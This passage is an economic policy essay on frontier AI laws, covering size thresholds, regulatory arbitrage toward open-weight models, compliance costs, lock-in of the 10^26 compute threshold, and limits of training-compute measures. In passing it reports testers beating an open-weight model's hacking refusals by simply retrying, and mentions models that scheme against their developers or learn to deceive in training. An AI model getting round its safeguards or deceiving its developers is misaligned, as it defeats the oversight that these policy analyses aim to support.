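*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Many more firms reported 49 employees than 50. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size, with about 12% reporting the same number two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

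They assumed that without the rules, firm sizes would follow a smooth curve, with steadily fewer firms at each larger size. They then calculated how large a cost would explain the excess of firms just below 50 employees and the shortage above. For manufacturing firms in 2000, it was equal to a 2.3% tax on labour. This estimate depends a lot on how quickly firms are assumed to lose efficiency as they grow, and other assumptions gave results from 0.7% to 5.9%. In the model, small firms gained because they avoided the duties and paid lower wages, while workers lost the most.

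But some of these firms may have been larger than they reported. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted employees from payroll records, which are hard to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. About 25% of firms that reported just under 50 employees had a works council or were trying to elect one, compared with 60% of those that reported just over 50.

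This weakens the evidence that the law kept firms small. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data, and found a less visible break at 50 employees but a similar cost. The cost was similar because their estimate relies mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold. But if many firms above the threshold ignored the duties, the estimate can't be the cost of fully obeying them.

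US banks provide better evidence. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, put extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further requirements on those with more than $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, examined quarterly data on US banks from 2001 to 2019. For every bank with $9–10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10–11 billion before the Act and 0.42 afterwards.

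The researchers found no such bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, which have no legal significance. When Congress relaxed many of the requirements in 2018, the estimated cost of crossing the $10 billion threshold fell by about half, and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. This pattern is hard to explain any other way. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) likewise found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly.

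The costs that would explain the bunching are small, at 0.41% of annual profits at the lower threshold and a further 0.11% at the higher one, or about $4.16 million a year for a bank with $50 billion in assets. Survey estimates of the cost of Dodd-Frank range from 1.8% to 9.9% of profits, 3 to 19 times as much. Banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate in surveys, although the surveys may also count costs that don't depend on crossing a threshold.

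Alvero and colleagues also simulated the banking market with and without the Act. With the Act, the largest banks gained market share even though they had the heaviest duties. Medium-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the Act's thresholds, and fewer small banks opened, partly because a new bank could expect to face the rules if it succeeded. The number of banks fell by only 0.18%.

### What carries over to frontier AI

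The app study is a poor guide to the frontier AI laws. GDPR covered tiny developers, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act is aimed at small ones. The study is a better guide to what might have happened under broad bills like the original one in Texas.

The vendor study may apply better to AI developers, because business customers choose between them much as websites choose between vendors. A bank that wants to use a frontier model might prefer a developer with a published safety framework and, from 2028, an independent audit. An exempt developer would then lose some sales or do the same work voluntarily. But I expect this effect to be weaker, because websites could be fined for what they shared with a vendor, whereas SB 53 puts no duties on a developer's customers.

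Bunching also seems less likely. Thousands of French firms and dozens of banks were close to a threshold, but the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. Many AI companies also grow too fast to stay near a threshold for long. A developer whose annual revenue doubles from $400 million to $800 million skips the $25 million band in which staying below the threshold would be more profitable.

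A developer could instead stay below the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above the threshold and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts don't establish that any developer is avoiding the threshold. A test like the one for banks would look for an unusual number of models just below 10^26, and fifteen models are too few to show such a pattern.

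Raising rivals' costs is also hard under these laws. The main duties impose mostly fixed costs, and exempt developers can undercut anyone who raises prices. The Illinois audit requirement might be an exception. If only a few firms are qualified to audit a frontier model and the richest developers book most of their time, a company with $600 million in revenue could pay much more for its audit. Salop and Scheffman studied a similar tactic, in which a firm buys more of an input than it needs, which raises the price for its rivals. Nobody will know whether auditors are scarce until the audits begin.

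The EU's rules are more likely to burden a small developer, because the systemic-risk tier has no revenue test. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model above 10^25 FLOP has the same four duties as Google, unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. If complying cost $5 million a year, the start-up would spend a quarter of its revenue on it.

The size of EU fines might also lead some developers to stay out of the EU market. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors dropped more vendors than those with a large share, possibly because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue. The AI Act's fines do too. For a developer that earns 5% of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue equals 60% of its annual EU revenue.

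### Compliance costs and training budgets

Cost estimates for AI laws are rough, and those from the American Enterprise Institute concern broader laws than SB 53. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) examines AB 1018, a bill on automated systems that make important decisions about people. The bill's definitions were so broad that the state's water board warned Excel workbooks might count. Rinehart asked four language models to estimate the cost and got $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years.

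AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* used the same method for other rules, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work. It calls existing estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable", but it's not obvious that a language model's guess is any better. Unlike the Dodd-Frank study, AEI had no comparable data on real behaviour to check its estimates against.

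Even ten times Rinehart's highest figure would be only $6 million a year, close to the hypothetical $5 million. A frontier developer's cost could be higher, since its safety tests need expensive staff and computing. But the law adds little cost for a developer that already had a safety framework, while a newcomer that crossed $500 million in revenue without one would have to pay the full cost of compliance.

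Training costs far more. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour for a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million. If the chip averaged 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, they would cost about $140 million. SB 1047 and an earlier version of the RAISE Act used a similar threshold, applying to models with at least $100 million in computing costs. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

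| Yearly compliance cost (hypothetical) | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $500 million in revenue | Extra revenue needed to recover it at a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 1% | $25 million |
| $20 million | 20% | 4% | $100 million |
| $50 million | 50% | 10% | $250 million |

Start-up investors such as Andreessen Horowitz object that a large company can easily pay for lawyers and safety staff, while a start-up has to take the money from engineering. Dickinson argues from history that early laws on a new technology tend to entrench incumbents and push innovation into less regulated fields. The app study is the best evidence for the investors' objection. If nobody can tell which start-up will become the next OpenAI, a rule that discourages a few entrants might remove an important competitor without anyone noticing. The bank simulation suggests that exempting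 small companies doesn't fully solve this, because founders and investors look ahead to when the company outgrows the exemption.

The reply is that training costs keep out far more competitors than compliance does. A start-up that can raise $100 million for a training run can probably find another $5 million, and the main duties under the state laws wouldn't apply until its revenue passed $500 million, when the cost would be 1% of revenue. This seems right to me for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, unless compliance costs ten times what the example assumes. The reply is weaker for the EU, where the compute threshold is a tenth as high. On the same assumptions about chips, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and $5 million a year is more than a third of that.

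The reply would also be weaker if legislators extended the laws to cheaper models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, although CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, but only if the developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months. It would therefore exempt a start-up whose only model cost $6 million, even if that model was dangerous.

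## Risks that move outside the regulated group

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a firm, place or form that a rule does not cover. It usually begins when a rule makes an activity more expensive for the firms it covers. These firms raise their prices or turn some customers away, and the customers they lose go to firms the rule does not cover. The regulator then watches a smaller share of the risk, even if every covered firm obeys.

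This doesn't always defeat the rule. Suppose a rule removes a fraction r of the risk from each unit of activity that stays inside it. A fraction m of the activity moves out, and each unit that moves becomes k times as risky as it was before the rule. The rule still reduces total risk as long as

m < r / (k − 1 + r)

If the activity is as risky outside the regulated group as it was before the rule (k = 1), the rule lowers total risk unless all of the activity moves outside. If the activity is twice as risky outside (k = 2) and the rule cuts the risk inside by 30%, total risk rises once more than about 23% of the activity has moved.

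### Mortgage lending after the financial crisis

US mortgages are probably the best-measured case. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits, so they escape the capital requirements and much of the supervision that banks face. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) reports that their share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015.

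Banks faced stricter rules in those years, but online lenders such as Quicken Loans had also made it easier to apply for a mortgage. To isolate the effect of regulation, the economists compared counties. Borrowers everywhere could use the same websites, but banks in some counties were more exposed to four new burdens:

- higher capital requirements
- stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect loan payments for a fee
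- lawsuits over earlier mortgages
- a transfer to a tougher supervisor after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed in 2011

Where banks were more exposed, they cut their lending more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

To isolate the effect of technology, the economists compared shadow banks that worked mainly online with those that did not. Neither group was subject to the bank rules, so differences between them were more likely to come from technology. The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience. Using a model of the whole market, the economists then attributed about 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. These estimates depend on assumptions about how borrowers choose a lender, so the county comparisons are stronger evidence.

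The study provides stronger evidence that lending moved than that it became more dangerous. Shadow banks sold most of their loans to investors, with backing from government-supported institutions such as Fannie Mae. These institutions also backed many of the banks' loans, so much of the risk of default ended up with them whoever made the loan.

### Models that frontier laws miss

A customer who wants to avoid a covered AI developer can use a smaller developer, a foreign one or an open-weight model. These options overlap, because most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies and were trained with less compute than the laws' thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, both below even the EU's threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored about the same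 on Epoch's index of general capabilities as Grok 4, which Epoch speculatively estimates took 86 times as much compute.

The laws don't exempt foreign developers, but a developer in Beijing may have no staff or assets where those laws apply, and customers can run a published model on their own computers.

Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options, and users can remove the safeguards it trained into the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

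The importance of this gap depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In the latest estimate, from December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's score on a general index. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it grew because no better open-weight model appeared in the following month. Developers may have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models, so the real lag could be larger.

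Hacking ability matters more for catastrophic risk than a general score does, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, and Epoch's Barry estimated it at six to seven months in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Published in 2026 | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General capabilities, best open-weight model | 93 days |
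| Raschka | December | General capabilities, best US open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May | General capabilities, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure was lower than the six to ten months it gave for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

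On these figures, a rule that covers only closed frontier models applies to a new level of capability for about three to seven months before anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model that matches it. AISI treats this period as time for defenders to prepare. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, published on December 1, matches the general score of Claude Fable 5, one of two models whose export the US government restricted in June. This suggests how quickly a restriction on one company's model can lose its effect, though a matching general score doesn't prove matching hacking ability.

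### The 2026 dispute over open weights

One response is to extend controls to open-weight models. Masnick (2026), a fierce critic of the idea, reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration considered restricting them in July 2026. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on foreign developers that train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had told a Senate committee in June that the Chinese company Alibaba was doing this on a huge scale.

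Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights, arguing that open weights create competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. OpenAI and Google signed several days late. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, didn't sign. Restricting open weights would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so its position is consistent with entry-barrier capture. It is equally consistent with a sincere concern that releasing weights can't be undone.

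By September the immediate threat of a ban had passed. Mozilla, which promotes open software, reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Several legal writers had looked for narrower measures. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, called for mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it came from. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence to publish model weights might conflict with constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

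### Koonin's argument from global competition

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that any national rule can control the development of AI and gives three reasons in *Regulating AI Development* (2026).

An agreement to restrain AI would face three obstacles. First, compliance would be hard to verify. Training a dangerous AI model looks from outside like any other computing job, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. By contrast, inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant by satellite, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Second, governments would have strong reasons to cheat because AI brings military as well as economic power, and democracies would find cheating harder to hide. Third, AI has too many benefits, from cancer diagnosis to crop yields, for voters to tolerate restraint for long.

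Koonin applies this to proposals for supervising AI developers the way banks are supervised. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI developer that disliked its supervisor could "relocate, distribute, or open-source".

The verification argument is weaker for frontier models than for models a few months behind them. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. By a common rule of thumb, training it on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the US threshold. Kimi K2.5 took close to that amount, so a capable model could escape notice. The chips and electricity for a run of 10^26 operations are much harder to hide.

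Relocation would also achieve less than Koonin implies. A developer that moved abroad would still be subject to the EU's and New York's rules if it sold its model there, and it would have to find chips, power and engineers in its new location. Open-sourcing the model would avoid supervision more effectively, but the developer would lose much of the income from selling access.

The argument from self-interest depends on how much a rule slows developers down. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A licensing system that delayed each American release by three months would use up almost half of the average lead. Publishing a safety framework should delay a release much less.

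Koonin still wants frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body in confidence. That is more than SB 53 requires. But he objects to presenting such duties as control over AI worldwide.

### If dangerous capabilities spread

Even within one country, rules based on company size may cover too little. If a cheap model could help someone build a biological weapon, supervising only the five richest developers would leave most of the danger unaddressed. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this objection perhaps more concerning than the risk that companies will split up to avoid the rules.

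They reply that the frontier would still pose its own risks. Some would be new, such as a model that schemes against its developer during training. Others would be existing risks made worse, because the most capable agents could carry out more of an attack on their own.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer only partial measures for everyone outside the regulated group. If a manageable number of smaller firms built a certain kind of dangerous model, a second set of company-based rules could cover those firms. If such models were widespread, governments might consider strict limits on owning and using them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models.

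The reply shows that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but not how much of the total risk they would cover. The short lag in hacking ability makes that question a near-term concern.

### Reasons not to look for danger

A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous capabilities, whoever built it. That would fix the coverage problem in principle, but it would also discourage developers from testing for those capabilities, because finding them would bring legal obligations.

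Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability, and that such a finding would bring the developer under duties costing $30 million. The expected cost of testing is then $7 million:

$1 million + 0.2 × $30 million = $7 million

A developer that values early warning of a problem at $4 million will skip the test. Under a trigger based on company size, the test costs only $1 million and is worth running. The risk in this example stays inside the company but goes undetected. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful now, because most of what the public knows about dangerous capabilities comes from the large developers.

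Requiring the test would help only if officials could specify it well. Experts still disagree, for instance, about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive, and such tendencies may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

Current laws probably contain milder versions of the same incentive. A developer's framework under SB 53 may commit it to costly safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, which gives the developer a reason not to test thoroughly for that capability. In the EU, test results that show weak capabilities can save a developer money by helping it rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

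### How a weak standard can lower safety

Responsibility can also move along a supply chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist company that develops general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. Each can invest in the product's performance and safety.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
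2. The generalist builds the model to some level of performance and safety.
3. The specialist improves it further and sells it.
4. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety.

Either company can also walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, the two companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company that adds x units of safety pays x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is 0.5.

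Now suppose the regulator requires a final level of 0.4 from the specialist alone, which is below the 0.5 the product already reaches. The generalist knows that the specialist can't sell anything below 0.4. If the generalist contributes 0.25 as before, it earns half of 0.5, minus a cost of 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. If it contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.4, and the generalist earns half of that at no cost, or 0.2. So the generalist stops investing in safety, and the final level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

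| Minimum safety | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.3 for generalist only | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1850 | 0.2125 |
| 0.3 for generalist, 0.6 for specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |

(The gains are each company's share of the revenue from safety, minus what it spends on safety.)

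In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.6 would make it safer, though the specialist would do all the work. The rule in the last row benefits both companies. Each would like to invest more if the other did too, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so. The rule makes that promise binding.

Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule, some weak standard for the specialist backfires, but a standard for the generalist alone never backfires. This supports putting duties on the original developer, as the US frontier laws do, and suggests caution about regulating only the uses of AI. The result isn't an argument against use-based rules that are demanding or that accompany duties on the developer.

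The result needs several assumptions:

- Customers pay more for a safer product.
- Safety is a single quantity that the regulator can measure and enforce.
- The specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out.
- The proofs cover one generalist and one specialist, without competitors.

The third assumption is doubtful for frontier risks. A hospital software company can add checks on medical advice, but it can't easily remove a tendency to deceive that an AI system learned in training. The specialist might then be unable to meet the standard at all, which would make the case for regulating the developer stronger than in the model, although for a different reason. Competition could weaken the effect, because a generalist that cut its safety work might lose specialists to a rival. Letting the two companies negotiate their revenue shares didn't remove the effect in simulations. Nobody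 has yet tested the model against real companies.

### Displacement in AI so far

Use of models outside the frontier laws has grown. Aspen Digital reports that most tokens AI produces in working applications now come from open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, calculate that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the rate of OpenAI's developer interface in late March.

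Neither source links this growth to regulation, and price is a simpler explanation. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cost of complying with SB 53, spread over a large developer's sales, could explain very little of that difference. The state laws are also too recent to have had much effect.

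The open-weight boom that Cloutier and colleagues describe began around the time Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in response to the June export restriction. Customers who suddenly lost a supplier had an obvious reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. But strong new open-weight models also came out that summer, and usage totals can't separate the two causes.

The other forms of displacement are still predictions. No frontier developer is known to have moved abroad to escape a safety law, and there is no good evidence that risky projects have shifted to start-ups below the thresholds.

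A study like the one on mortgages would need to compare customers who face different rules but can choose among the same models. Customers in Europe and elsewhere may fit, now that the EU can fine model providers. If European customers moved to exempt developers faster than similar customers elsewhere, regulation would be a likely cause. Comparing closed models from covered and exempt developers would help to rule out the appeal of open weights as an explanation, much as Buchak and colleagues compared online and traditional shadow banks.

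## How early rules become hard to change

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set 10^26 operations as a temporary threshold for deciding which developers had to report to the government. The Department of Commerce was supposed to replace it but never finished that work, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since put the same figure into law.

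A rule can last because it still works or because replacing it has become too difficult. Economists first studied this distinction in competing technologies, and political scientists later applied their ideas to laws.

### Increasing returns

W. Brian Arthur set out the standard theory of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more valuable to the next one. A small early lead then attracts more users, which widens the lead.

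Suppose five states choose, one after another, whether to define a frontier developer by training compute or by research spending. To the first state, a compute trigger is worth 10 and a spending trigger 7. Each state that adopts the compute trigger raises its value to the next state by 1, because the next state can reuse the same forms and auditors. Each state that adopts the spending trigger would raise that trigger's value by 4, because accountants would learn how to measure AI research spending.

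| State | Compute, if all earlier states chose compute | Spending, if all earlier states chose compute | Spending, if all earlier states chose spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 60 | – | 75 |

The first state picks compute because it would get 10 from compute and only 7 from spending, and the others follow. Together they get 60, although they could have had 75 if all five had picked spending. Each state made the best choice available to it at the time. If the first state had picked spending for some local reason, the second would have done the same, because spending would then have given it 11 and compute only 10, and all five would have ended up with spending.

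Leaving the path also gets harder. A state that switched to spending would give up 4 if it acted second and 7 if it acted fifth. In Arthur's own model, users have different tastes and arrive in random order. One technology eventually takes the whole market, but nobody can predict which one from the users' tastes.

The result depends on increasing returns, meaning that each trigger becomes more valuable as more states adopt it. Without them, every state would correctly choose the compute trigger, whatever order they chose in.

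### Path dependence in politics

Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that early choices matter even more in politics than in markets. A company with a better product can profit by persuading people to switch, but nobody profits from replacing a bad statute with a good one. Politicians also face election before most long-term benefits arrive, and lawmakers often make institutions hard to change so that their opponents can't undo them after the next election.

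Compliance spending is one source of this resistance. A company deciding whether to support a new law should consider the cost of switching to it, though not the money already spent on the old one. Suppose complying with a law costs a developer $5 million a year, and a better law would cost it $4 million a year plus $8 million to build new systems. At a saving of $1 million a year, the developer would need eight years to recover the switching cost. That is a very long time in AI, so it would probably prefer the worse law.

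Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it, even if they once opposed it. In 2018, when the Environmental Protection Agency was reconsidering its limits on mercury from power plants, the utilities' trade associations asked it to leave the limits in place. Many utilities had fought the limits a few years earlier, but by 2018 the industry had spent more than $18 billion on meeting them.

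Officials and experts also build their work around the first version of a rule. New York is setting up an office to run its law, and Illinois will need auditors who know its requirements. California recently enacted two more laws, one on independent verification organisations and one creating a registry of AI auditors. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's first decisions about applying the law to shape how it manages AI risk for years. One member of their writing group now works at California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI. This is normal in a small field, but it means many of the people best able to redesign the law have careers connected to the current one.

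A rule can become hard to change because some groups benefit from it directly. Auditors gain customers from an audit requirement and would lose them without it. A developer whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train benefits from a threshold of 10^26 and would have a reason to fight a lower one. These groups hardly exist yet, because no Illinois audit has taken place and few developers are close to the threshold. This cause has the least evidence in AI of those Pierson's theory would suggest.

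Early rules become harder to change when other lawmakers copy them. New York and Illinois both adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the federal FRONTIER Act starts from the same number. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Copying saves a developer money because it can calculate one number for four governments, and it lets regulators compare the developer's reports. These advantages are increasing returns in Arthur's sense, and they would make it harder for a fifth government to choose a better rule.

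Copying another state's law can also remove useful variety. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amendments that aligned the law with California's seem to have dropped that clause.

### Persistence doesn't prove a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people are far too quick to diagnose lock-in. They are best known for disputing the claim that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the Dvorak layout is faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they traced much of the evidence for Dvorak to a poorly controlled US Navy experiment in which August Dvorak, who held the patent, was apparently involved. A 1956 government test found that retraining typists on Dvorak wasn't worth the cost.

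In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations that are often all called "lock-in". Sometimes an early choice persists and does no harm. Sometimes people regret the choice later, but couldn't have known better when they made it. The choice is a real error only if a better option was available, people could have known this, and switching would have been worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis thought such errors were rare in markets, because someone could usually make money by correcting them.

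Pierson answered that this defence relies on the profit motive and works poorly for laws. But critics of the 10^26 threshold must still name a better trigger and show that legislators could have adopted it. Ball and Ramakrishnan published their spending trigger in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, so an alternative was available, but nobody has shown that it would track danger more closely. The choice legislators made in 2025 therefore looks more like one they may later regret than an error. Keeping the threshold after learning that it no longer works could be an error.

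### Callander's race

If waiting brings better information, it might seem sensible to delay regulation until the harms of AI are clear. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter by an economist and political scientist at Stanford, explains why that can fail:

1. Policymakers don't yet know which rules would be best.
2. They can learn only a little in laboratories. Most harms become visible when people use the technology widely.
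3. Wide use makes the industry bigger, and a bigger industry has more political power.
4. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them.

Callander calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group. Suppose policymakers will know enough when the industry's revenue reaches $80 billion, but the industry can block new rules once its revenue reaches $60 billion. The industry will be able to block rules before policymakers know enough, whether it takes two years or ten to grow. Slowing its growth doesn't help, because policymakers' knowledge and the industry's power both depend on that growth. Policymakers would have to learn more from a given amount of growth or weaken the connection between size and political power, which is the aim of Callander's own remedies.

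Size doesn't automatically give an industry power. Callander lists four things that turn size into power: the number of votes the industry can deliver, public sympathy, money, and the location of its voters. Frontier developers have a lot of money, but they employ few people and much of the public fears what they make. The poor results of AI election spending in 2026 suggest that money alone is a weak substitute for the other three.

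Callander argues that politics can lock in a technology as well as a rule. The first firms in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. A newcomer with a different approach risks facing a standard that works against it, so it copies the incumbents, and other approaches never get a proper trial. Callander sees this political lock-in as pure waste because, unlike ordinary technological lock-in, it doesn't bring useful experience.

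The chapter does not test this argument. It has no data or formal model, and its closest example is a footnote on the crypto industry, the largest US political contributor in the 2024 elections. A test would need a standard that early firms had lobbied for and a rival approach that suffered because of it.

A possible future case is a rule requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, which is easy for developers of closed models but impossible for those that have published their weights. California officials proposed shutdown powers in November 2026, but there is no evidence that closed developers asked for them to hurt open-weight rivals. So far there is little evidence for Callander's claim about technology. The biggest recent change of approach, to models that reason at length before answering, came after the first compute thresholds, and OpenAI, an early leader, introduced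 it.

### How 10^26 spread

Compute thresholds allow a better test of path dependence, because the same number has moved through several laws while the technology changed.

Biden's order told developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the Secretary was supposed to update regularly. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26, but Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

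EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 training operations in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, probably the most capable model of that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold therefore covered the leading model of the time, while the American one was set for the next generation.

SB 1047 brought the 10^26 compute threshold to California in February 2024. The original bill would also have covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. This clause would have let the law keep up with better algorithms, but it also made coverage harder to predict, and legislators removed it that summer when they added the $100 million cost test. The amended bill would still have required a state agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

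Early versions of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. An amendment replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Each round of drafting kept the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and removed something that might have corrected it.

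### What training compute no longer measures

In 2023, training compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability because developers improved their models mostly by training them on more data with more chips. Since then, capability has become much less closely tied to training compute.

One reason is that models now do more of their computation while people are using them. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, leading models have been able to reason through a problem at length before answering. This computation doesn't count towards a training threshold, although it can determine whether the model solves the problem. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that companies combine several models with other software, so part of a system's capability comes from outside any single model.

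Reinforcement learning is another. After a model has learned to predict text (pretraining), developers have it practise tasks such as coding and reward its successes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) explains how this training can defeat a limit on AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

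凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also thought developers could deliberately make their loss look worse with almost no downside.

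California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold can still miss large gains in capability because reinforcement learning can produce them with little compute. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3's final training run.

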